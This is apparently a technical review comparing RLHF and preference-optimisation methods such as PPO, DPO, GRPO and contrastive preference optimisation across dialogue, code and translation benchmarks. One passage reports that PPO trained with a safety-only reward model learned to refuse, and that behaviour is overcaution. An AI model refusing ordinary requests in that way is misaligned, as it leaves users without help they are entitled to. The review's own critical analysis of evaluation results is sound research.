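A high AlpacaEval score doesn't guarantee good results on other benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept raising AlpacaEval scores but lowered scores on IFEval and grade-school mathematics. PPO's average lead over DPO was 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.1 points across all their instruction-following tests.

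### PPO and DPO on dialogue

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO often did best on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. For dialogue, they trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. A separate reward model, which neither method used in training, then scored the results:

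| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO on the model's own responses | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO, which used a learned reward model to label new responses from the policy, closed about 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. This suggests that most of PPO's advantage came from training on the policy's own responses with a reward model rather than from the PPO algorithm.

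GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than offline DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and worse on 30, with 28 ties. A 42 to 30 split could easily arise by chance. Human raters favoured PPO by 45 to 29, which is somewhat stronger evidence for PPO. They agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time, although ties make exact agreement harder.

Xu, Fu and colleagues trained PPO for five passes over the data, compared with two for DPO, and added advantage normalisation, larger batches and a slowly moving reference model to PPO. These additions made little difference on dialogue, where their basic PPO already scored 0.706, well above both versions of DPO.

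The safety results are harder to interpret. In the main comparison on Llama-2-7B, the PPO model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the DPO model 95.8%, and the PPO model was also more helpful. But the DPO figures match those from a run on filtered data, which kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, while the PPO figures match those from a run on the full data.

On the full data, PPO's lead was much larger. When both methods started from a model the team had fine-tuned on safe responses, PPO's responses were safe 99.6% of the time and DPO's 71.8%. With the filtered data, DPO was slightly safer than PPO (95.8% against 94.9%) and considerably more helpful, although the two may have started from different fine-tuned models. According to the team, PPO learned to refuse because a reward model trained only on safe-versus-unsafe pairs learns nothing about helpfulness.

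### PPO and DPO on code

For code, Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on programming-contest problems, using test cases to decide whether a program was correct. The PPO reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, mostly sampled from the model. If none of the model's programs were correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset.

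The APPS figures below are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. On CodeContests, a harder set, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten after checking them on public tests.

| Test and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory, 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
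| APPS, introductory, 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition level, 34B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO improved on supervised training at 13 and 34 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. Iterative DPO lowered performance in every case. Offline DPO did worse still on CodeContests, where it trained on the dataset's stored programs. It solved no problems, and much of its output was meaningless.

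This collapse resembles the likelihood displacement described earlier. The starting model mattered. With a 13B Code Llama, DPO solved an average of 0.24% of the APPS problems without prior supervised fine-tuning on the task and 12.8% with it. PPO solved 13.8% without supervised fine-tuning and 15.1% with it. The team did not test whether a likelihood term on the correct programs would have prevented the collapse.

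Whether PPO outperformed iterative DPO on code depended on PPO's tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the added techniques, PPO reduced the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO. Advantage normalisation brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%.

DPO had less training in which to improve in these experiments. It stopped after one pass because its performance was already getting worse, while PPO trained for 16. Changing DPO's $\beta$ made little difference on APPS, so a poor choice of $\beta$ probably doesn't explain its results.

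### The same comparison on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and PPO on each of five datasets, using up to 60,908 pairs. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs, and PPO generated responses to the same prompts. The overall scores are averages over six categories of benchmark:

| Preference data | DPO, overall | PPO, overall | DPO, coding | PPO, coding |
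|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on all five datasets, with a statistically significant average lead of 0.7 points. Its most consistent advantage was in coding, partly because DPO lowered the coding score on three datasets while PPO lowered it on none.

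The other category averages are less reliable. PPO led by 2.3 points on safety, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly ahead on average. DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness, mostly because of an eight-point lead on Nectar. PPO's 1.3-point lead on reasoning also came largely from Nectar. The team noticed that PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may have helped on mathematics.

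The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's overall score varied by 6.3 points across these five datasets, and by 9.5 across the 14 that the team tested with DPO alone. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 60.3 with one overall rating per response, and 61.0 when the team averaged separate ratings of the same responses for qualities such as helpfulness. This gain from relabelling was as large as PPO's average lead.

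With UltraFeedback, DPO improved on the starting model by 4.2 points, and switching to PPO added another 1.2. Using the larger reward model described earlier with PPO then added half as much as that switch. PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled responses. Training with prompts from a grade-school mathematics dataset and a 70B reward model raised accuracy on that dataset's test from 46% to 62%. A broader mix of extra mathematics and coding prompts did not improve overall performance.

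The order was the same for Llama 3 8B, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. Adding the broader mix of prompts then cut the average to 58.9, below the model's 61.3 before preference training, so one poor choice can easily erase PPO's small advantage.

### Why fresh responses helped

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They used IPO, an offline loss that also works on fresh responses:

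$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Unlike DPO, IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, which is 5 at $\beta=0.1$. (The paper prints the target as $\beta/2$, but it also says that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which fits $1/(2\beta)$.)

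The tests covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human judges. It relabelled the original pairs, and the offline policy trained on them directly. For the online policy, a smaller preference model was trained on the relabelled pairs and then labelled new responses. Both policies had 770 million parameters. Online training used one group of settings, while offline training was tried with a range of learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths.

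Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations.

Online training might do better simply because it uses a wider range of responses. To test this, the team saved all the responses from an online run and used them for offline training. Keeping the responses in their original order reproduced the online run. Shuffling them removed most of the advantage, except on the Chatbot Arena task. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that slightly old responses can work as well as new ones. The results therefore depend on when the policy is trained on each response, as well as on which responses are used.

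Using better responses did not close the gap between offline and online training either. The team had a fully trained online policy write both responses in every pair, but offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model or a model close to it worked better. This suggests that offline data help most when they resemble what the model already writes, even if the responses are worse.

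Ranking accuracy did not predict response quality either. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

With a loss that only imitates the better response, a gap between online and offline training remained on most tasks, though shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters. These experiments are strong evidence for training on fresh responses, but they did not include PPO. The team also measured win rates on prompts from the training set, so the results don't show how well either method generalises to new prompts.

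### No consistent winner in 2025

Ackermann and colleagues tested PPO, DPO and weighted preference optimisation (WPO) on summarisation and chat. WPO is a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to generate, to make stored data behave more like fresh data. All three methods used the same starting models and labelled pairs.

In the win rates given earlier, standard on-policy training, without the corrected reward model, beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three. With Pythia models on summaries, it won at 1 billion parameters and lost at 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The 2.8B model did much better once the team changed the reward model and KL reference, so the original run had probably over-optimised its reward model or used unsuitable settings. The losses at the larger sizes therefore don't show that PPO gets worse as models grow.

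WPO scored at most 3.3 points above DPO and at most 3.1 below it, and the average difference was close to zero. Reweighting stored pairs evidently did not work as well here as generating new responses. In another test with the 1B model, the offline methods did better than the online ones when labelled pairs were scarce, but worse when there were more. A reward model trained on few pairs gives PPO unreliable rewards.

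Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared PPO and DPO across more models in *TaP*. TaP generates Chinese preference data from a catalogue of university subjects, with GPT-4 choosing the better responses. They trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Each model had two versions, fine-tuned on different supervised data, which gave ten starting points. They tested the trained models on AlignBench, where a language model rates answers to Chinese questions out of 10.

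The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, averaged over the ten starting points:

| Preference data | Number of pairs | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaP | 261,874 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Huozi-RLHF | 16,918 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | 10,735 | −0.24 | +0.01 |

On the TaP data, PPO and DPO each won five comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but DPO won eight when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with PPO needing more labelled pairs, since DPO's lead is largest on the smallest dataset. DeepSeek-V3's scores do not show this pattern. Differences this small therefore depend on the judge, and neither method has a reliable advantage.

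Data again had a larger effect. Replacing Huozi-RLHF with TaP raised DPO's average score by 0.49 with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4 had labelled the TaP data, which may have inflated that gain, but the same change raised DPO's average by 0.32 with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

The *RewardBench 2* experiments described earlier, also from 2025, gave a similar picture.

### Small models trained on dialogue

Two studies come from the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train small models on roughly as much language as a child hears. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on conversations between children and caregivers. They then used DPO to make it prefer a child's real reply to a random one of the same length.

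The starting model gave the real reply the higher probability in 64.3% of about 8,000 new pairs of this kind. DPO raised this to 68.4%. PPO lowered it to between 60.6% and 63.7%, depending on which of four rewards the team used. The rewards included word overlap with a larger model's reply and a quality rating from another language model.

The test favours DPO, because DPO trained on pairs built the same way as the test pairs, while PPO received only indirect rewards. It also measures how well a model ranks replies, which Tang and colleagues found poorly predicts how well it writes them. When the larger model wrote the preferred replies, DPO scored only 64.9%, so most of its advantage came from training on real children's replies. Padovani and colleagues didn't tune either method extensively, and some PPO runs were unstable.

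*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu et al., 2025) reports one of the few tests of contrastive preference optimisation on dialogue. In its system, ContingentChat, a 125-million-parameter student model replies to part of a telephone conversation, and a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a better reply. The student is then trained with the teacher's reply as the preferred response and its own as the rejected one. Training runs for five rounds on different conversations, and the student writes new replies in each round, so the process is closer to semi-online than offline training.

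The team compared contrastive preference optimisation with ORPO, which also combines imitation of the preferred response with a contrast between the two and needs no reference model. They combined several measures of vocabulary and cohesion into one score:

| Maximum text length in tokens | Contrastive preference optimisation | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.496 | 0.459 |
| 2,048 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
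| 4,096 | 0.389 | 0.346 |

Salhan and colleagues argue that contrastive preference optimisation scored higher at 1,024 tokens because it stayed closer to the teacher's replies. This is plausible, but ORPO also imitates those replies, and the scores do not measure closeness to the teacher. The combined score is also a loose measure of cohesion. At 1,024 tokens, contrastive preference optimisation scored higher on vocabulary and consistency of verb tense, but ORPO had more word overlap between neighbouring sentences.

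Human judges, who saw only ten dialogues, rated the two 1,024-token models identically, as grammatical and cohesive but lacking in appropriateness, coherence and two other qualities. The study did not include a PPO model, so it provides no evidence on how contrastive preference optimisation compares with on-policy reinforcement learning.

### Which results hold up

All of these studies started the competing methods from the same model, but they differed in the other conditions:

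| Comparison | Same preference data? | Source of reward or labels for new responses | Tuning and training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Fu and colleagues, dialogue | Yes | Reward model | More passes and added techniques for PPO | PPO ahead |
| Xu, Fu and colleagues, code | Same problems, different programs | Test cases | 16 passes for PPO, one for DPO | PPO ahead |
| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | Reward model trained on the same pairs | Pilot runs for both, much more compute for PPO | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
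| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Preference model trained on the same pairs | Wider search for offline training | Online ahead, no PPO |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Yes | Reward model trained on the same pairs | Longer training for PPO on summaries | Three wins each |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Reward model | Same validation set for both | About even |
| Padovani and colleagues | No | Four automatic rewards | Little tuning for either | DPO ahead on its own kind of test |
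| Salhan and colleagues | Same conversations, different student replies | Teacher model | Five rounds for both | Mixed, no PPO |

The advantage of fresh responses in the experiments by Tang and colleagues is the best-supported result, because both methods used the same loss and the offline method had the wider search. PPO's lead in coding across five datasets is also fairly well supported, though PPO used much more compute. On dialogue, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO even without their added techniques.

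The code experiments show that well-tuned PPO can improve on supervised training when tests supply the reward. They are weaker evidence of how far PPO leads DPO, because the PPO and DPO models were trained on different programs and for different lengths of time. The 2025 results are evidence against any general claim that PPO produces better dialogue or summaries than DPO. An unsuitable reward model or a poor choice of settings is enough to make PPO perform worse than DPO.

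## Results on machine translation

Contrastive preference optimisation clearly improved ALMA, and in the closest comparison with on-policy training it roughly matched GRPO once both used the same reward. But small differences on translation benchmarks are hard to interpret because related quality-estimation models often label the training data, supply the reward and score the results.

### ALMA-R against GPT-4 and competition winners

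Xu and colleagues gave the name ALMA-R to the version of ALMA that they trained with contrastive preference optimisation. In 2024 they compared it with GPT-4 and with the winning systems from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which had also selected ALMA-R's training pairs, do not use a human reference, but COMET-22 does. The scores are averages over five languages:

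| System | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English | COMET-22, into English | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | COMET-22, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 81.50 | 86.74 | 84.59 | 82.66 | 92.76 | 87.00 |
| ALMA-R | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.21 | 85.74 | 94.05 | 87.74 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 85.63 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 87.68 |
| WMT winners | 81.19 | 87.13 | 85.60 | 84.81 | 93.78 | 88.40 |
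| Human references | 80.10 | 85.77 | – | 83.47 | 92.85 | – |

On KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, ALMA-R scored higher than GPT-4 and the winners when translating from English, and close to GPT-4 when translating into English. On COMET-22, however, the winners scored 0.66 points higher than ALMA-R when translating from English. People would agree with a difference of that size more than 80% of the time.

Xu and colleagues attribute such reversals to weak references and suspect that the winners had trained on text similar to the test set. On KIWI-22, an older and smaller quality-estimation model, ALMA-R and the winners scored almost equally when translating from English, at 83.34 and 83.41. Weak references cannot explain these scores because KIWI-22 does not use references. On the WMT23 test set, ALMA-R scored 1.25 points higher than the winners on KIWI-XXL and 1.50 points higher on XCOMET, but the KIWI-22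 scores again showed no difference.

The evidence that ALMA-R outperforms models trained with other methods is stronger. On COMET-22, it scored 0.20 points higher than the model given supervised training on the preferred translations when translating into English, and 0.67 points higher when translating from English. It outscored the DPO model by 0.66 and 0.97 points, respectively.

### How much did related metrics inflate the scores?

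In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for tuning and testing a system with the same or related metrics. In one experiment, they trained small Gemma models on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from 10 million either at random or with one of three quality-estimation metrics. For translation from English into Chinese, the top model on each of these three metrics was the one whose training data had been chosen with it. All three models also beat the one trained on random pairs on nearly every metric, so the improvement was probably real even though the ranking among the three was unreliable.

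The distortion was stronger when a metric chose among finished translations. Using COMET-22 to pick from 20 samples raised the COMET-22 score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences, from 43.23 to 39.75. Pombal and colleagues expect preference optimisation to behave more like data selection, because the metric influences the output only through training, but they did not test this.

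A test by Xu and colleagues supports that expectation. They retrained ALMA twice, once on labels from KIWI-XXL alone and once on labels from XCOMET alone. Each metric gave a higher score to the model trained on its own labels, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The model trained on the other metric's labels still beat ALMA by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The test cannot detect a bias that the two metrics share, and they could plausibly share one because they come from the same developer and were trained on similar data.

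BLEURT, a metric from outside the COMET family, rose by 0.8 points for translation into English and 1.0 for translation from English. BLEURT is only a partly independent check, since Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between BLEURT and COMET scores on individual translations. BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English. The drop could mean worse translations or just different wording.

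Xu and colleagues also argue that metric bias cannot explain the gains, because supervised training and DPO on the same data did not reliably raise the scores. This argument is weak, because a loss that hardly moves the policy towards the preferred translations would not raise the scores even if the metrics were biased in favour of those translations.

Human ratings are better evidence. Four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. ALMA's translations averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R's averaged 5.16. The raters scored ALMA-R higher on 37.5% of the sentences and ALMA higher on 22.2%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. BLEU had fallen by 2.2 points for this language pair, so a lower BLEU score did not mean worse translations here.

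Chinese to English was also the most favourable choice among the five directions into English. KIWI-XXL scores rose by 2.8 points there and by less than 0.8 in the other four. The raters did not see translations by GPT-4 or the WMT winners. So there is good evidence that ALMA-R improved on ALMA, but the claim that it beat the WMT winners depends mostly on the two metrics used to choose its training data.

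### Fluent translations with missing content

A quality-estimation model can also give a high score to a fluent translation that omits or invents content. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an English sentence about nearly 100 residents being evacuated. KIWI-XXL gave 80.1 to a Chinese translation that left the word "evacuated" in English, but only 73.9 to a correct translation.

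On HalOmi, a set of translations in which people have marked omissions and invented content, KIWI-XXL's average score was 64.3 for translations without omissions, 36.1 for those with partial omissions and 9.4 for those that left out everything. However, its correlation with the human labels was 0.54 when partial omissions were included and 0.66 without them. The paper's term "blind spot" is therefore too strong for the average, but the scores are unreliable for ranking individual translations, and developers use them for such rankings when they build preference pairs.

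A reward model that overrates translations with omissions can mislead both on-policy reinforcement learning and offline preference optimisation. Contrastive preference optimisation is especially vulnerable because its likelihood term trains the policy to reproduce the preferred translation, including any omission. Pairing only the best and worst candidates also tends to leave out translations with partial errors, which usually rank in the middle.

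Wang and colleagues correct the reward by having GPT-4o-mini rate how completely each translation matches the source. They multiply the KIWI-XXL score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, and 0.1 for no match. The half-translated Chinese sentence gets a factor of 0.3, so its score falls to 24.0 and the correct translation scores higher.

The correction does not always work. In another of the paper's examples, the source text is a German notice to recycle only completely emptied containers. The first translation omits both "only" and "completely" and scores 69.4, while the second omits just "completely" and scores 45.5. Multiplying the first score by 0.7 lowers it to 48.6, so the first translation still ranks higher. GPT-4o-mini also rated the second translation, which it had written, a full match.

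### Contrastive preference optimisation and GRPO on one base model

Wang and colleagues built this correction into multi-perspective multi-pair preference optimisation (M²PO), which changes both the data and the loss used in contrastive preference optimisation. For each of about 20,000 source sentences, GPT-4o-mini and the model to be trained write four translations each. An "augmented" reward combines the corrected KIWI-XXL score with the model's own confidence in the translation, which gains weight during training. M²PO then pairs the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. A further loss term trains the model to match the whole ranking.

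The experiment compared M²PO with the on-policy methods GRPO and GSPO on GemmaX2-28-9B, an open translation model with 9 billion parameters. The test used WMT23 texts in both directions between English and each of Chinese, German and Japanese. Coverage is Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source content a translation preserves.

| Method | Reward or labels | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
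| Starting model | – | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | KIWI-XXL | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| GRPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.14 | 89.01 |
| GSPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.35 | 88.94 |
| M²PO with a single pair | Augmented | 97.42 | 89.16 |
| GRPO | Augmented | 97.55 | 89.15 |
| GSPO | Augmented | 97.76 | 89.28 |
| M²PO | Augmented | 97.87 | 89.67 |

With KIWI-XXL as the reward, GRPO scored 0.42 points higher on XCOMET than contrastive preference optimisation. People would agree with an XCOMET difference of that size only slightly more than 60% of the time. Both methods raised coverage, GRPO by barely more, so there is no sign that GRPO exploited the flaw in KIWI-XXL more than offline training did.

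With the augmented reward, single-pair training and GRPO gave nearly equal results. Wang and colleagues describe the single-pair version as standard contrastive preference optimisation, but it may have kept the ranking term. Training on four pairs without that term reached a coverage of only 97.15, so if the single-pair version also lacked it, the extra pairs would have lowered coverage.

The methods used the same starting model and test set and, within each reward type, the same scoring. The appendix gives a group size of eight for GRPO and GSPO but no learning rate, training length, KL coefficient or list of training prompts, so we cannot tell whether the two were tuned as carefully as M²PO. The paper also reports one M²PO setting twice, with XCOMET scores of 89.24 and 89.44, so the noise is not negligible.

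The paper lists the training time of GRPO and GSPO as eight times that of M²PO. M²PO took about two hours on one H100 GPU, which implies about 16 hours for each on-policy run. The eightfold figure is the same for all four on-policy runs and equals the group size, so it may be a rough estimate. The comparison also appears to leave out the work of generating and scoring M²PO's 160,000 candidate translations, which included about $13 in API fees. The paper does not report a training time for contrastive preference optimisation itself.

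Half of M²PO's candidates came from GPT-4o-mini, while GRPO learned only from the policy's own translations, so M²PO's lead does not show that offline training is better in general. The offline pipeline was also tested without GPT-4o-mini, using an open model for the faithfulness labels. M²PO's coverage then fell to 97.37 and its XCOMET score to 89.16, about the same as GRPO with the augmented reward.

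Contrastive preference optimisation scored 96.74 on coverage and 88.42 on XCOMET when it used only GemmaX2's own translations. GRPO with KIWI-XXL scored 0.40 higher on coverage and 0.59 higher on XCOMET. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to isolating the benefit of fresh responses, which appears modest. When the preference pairs included GPT-4o-mini's translations, contrastive preference optimisation matched GRPO on coverage but closed only part of the gap on XCOMET.

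Metric interference affects these results too, because KIWI-XXL and XCOMET are related. M²PO scored above both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on XCOMET but below both on COMET-22. ALMA-R's lead over the WMT winners had also reversed on COMET-22. In an evaluation of 450 translations, experts judged 89.1% of M²PO's fully faithful, compared with 87.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 72.7% for the starting model. The improvement over the starting model is therefore convincing, but the lead over GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. The experts did not rate GRPO or contrastive preference optimisation.

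### GRPO without preference pairs

GRPO requires only source sentences and a way to score the policy's translations, so it can be used for the many languages where developers lack a strong model to write candidate translations. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used it to train NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages, on about 1,000 English sentences. The reward was the average of a score from the quality-estimation model COMET-Kiwi and a score for similarity of meaning between source and translation.

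They compared GRPO with supervised training on human translations of the same sentences. The table shows gains in chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, for the 600-million-parameter model:

| Language | Starting score | Supervised, three passes | GRPO, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 16.6 | +5.7 | +5.1 |
| Tibetan | 23.4 | +2.9 | +3.0 |
| Basque | 52.7 | +2.5 | +2.9 |
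| Swahili | 60.3 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| Yoruba | 24.3 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Average of 13 languages | – | +2.1 | +1.7 |

GRPO achieved about 80% of the average gain from supervised training without using any human translations. A single pass of supervised training gained only 1.1 points. The gains were measured in chrF++, which was not part of the reward, so they are less exposed to metric interference. However, most of them were too small for people to notice reliably. In blind comparisons of 50 sentence pairs per language, annotators preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's by 68% to 8% for Traditional Chinese, but had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish. Some of the gain in Traditional Chinese may come from correcting NLLB-200's known tendency to mix it with Simplified Chinese.

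Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps most where the starting model is weakest, but their correlations do not support this. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the correlation between starting score and gain was +0.28, and +0.67 without Traditional Chinese, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. For the smaller model, the correlation across all 13 languages was about −0.4, which could easily be due to chance.

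The reward model limits this approach. The team attributes the failure in Arabic partly to COMET-Kiwi scoring the language unreliably. In Tibetan, a longer run ended with chrF++ below 2 because the scores within each group became nearly identical, which makes GRPO amplify noise. Choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided this collapse.

Attia and Fikri's policy translates an English sentence into another language and back. The reward is the chrF++ score between the original and the result, so they don't need quality estimation. Across six languages, including Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara, this raised the 600-million-parameter NLLB model's average from 33.5 to 36.5. Back-translation, a standard method that trains on machine translations of text in the target language, reached 36.2. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, back-translation scored slightly higher, at 38.4 compared with 38.2.

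A round trip can succeed even when the translation in the middle is bad, for example if the model copies English words into it. To check for this, Attia and Fikri scored the translations with language models trained on each target language. Fluency improved in five languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri.

Another option is to reward agreement among the policy's own translations. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, score each sample $y_i$ in a group of $G$ by its average similarity $u$ to the whole group:

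$$R(y_i)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}u(y_i,y_j).$$

On WMT24 translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German, the trained model often matched or beat a method that generates many samples at test time and picks the one most similar to the others. The reward needs no human translations, but it can reinforce a shared mistake. Suppose three of four samples omit the same detail and the fourth is complete. The incomplete translations have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.7 to the complete one. If each sample's similarity to itself counts as 1, each incomplete translation gets a reward of 0.875 and the complete one gets 0.775.

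### Training on outdated corrections

At Amazon, Dhaipule and colleagues designed the offline method StalePO to learn from human corrections of an older system's output. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the correction and the old output, and $y_b$ for the starting model's own translation, its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right).$$

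The method also adds a token-level KL term to both rewards. Without it, the first update lowers only the probability of the old output, because the two gradient terms for the correction cancel when both rewards are zero. Once the old output's reward falls below the correction's, the loss lowers the probability of the correction too. At $r_w=0$ and $r_l=-1$, it pushes the old output down with a strength of 0.20 and the correction with 0.05.

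The team trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 24,000 corrections of English-to-Hindi translations, selected for improvements in style and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether new translations passed seven checks. The table shows changes from the starting model in percentage points, along with BLEU scores measured against human corrections:

| Method | Passed all checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | BLEU |
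|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | – | 37.4 |
| Supervised training on corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 39.1 |
| StalePO without the token-level KL term | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | 36.4 |

BLEU ranks supervised training first and StalePO last because it rewards similarity to the old corrections. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar overall gain from StalePO (13.8 points) and a smaller loss of accuracy (3.5 points). Most of that loss came from minor untranslated passages, not from omissions or mistranslations. For English to Turkish, the team used 10,000 unselected corrections, and the gain was 4.6 points according to the automatic judge. No human checked this result.

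Dhaipule and colleagues treat supervised training as a stand-in for contrastive preference optimisation, since both imitate the correction. The small overall gain from supervised training suggests that imitation leaves much of the information in these corrections unused, but not that it does serious harm. They also did not test an on-policy method such as GRPO, which could have used the seven checks as its reward without any corrections but would have needed a large model to judge every new translation.
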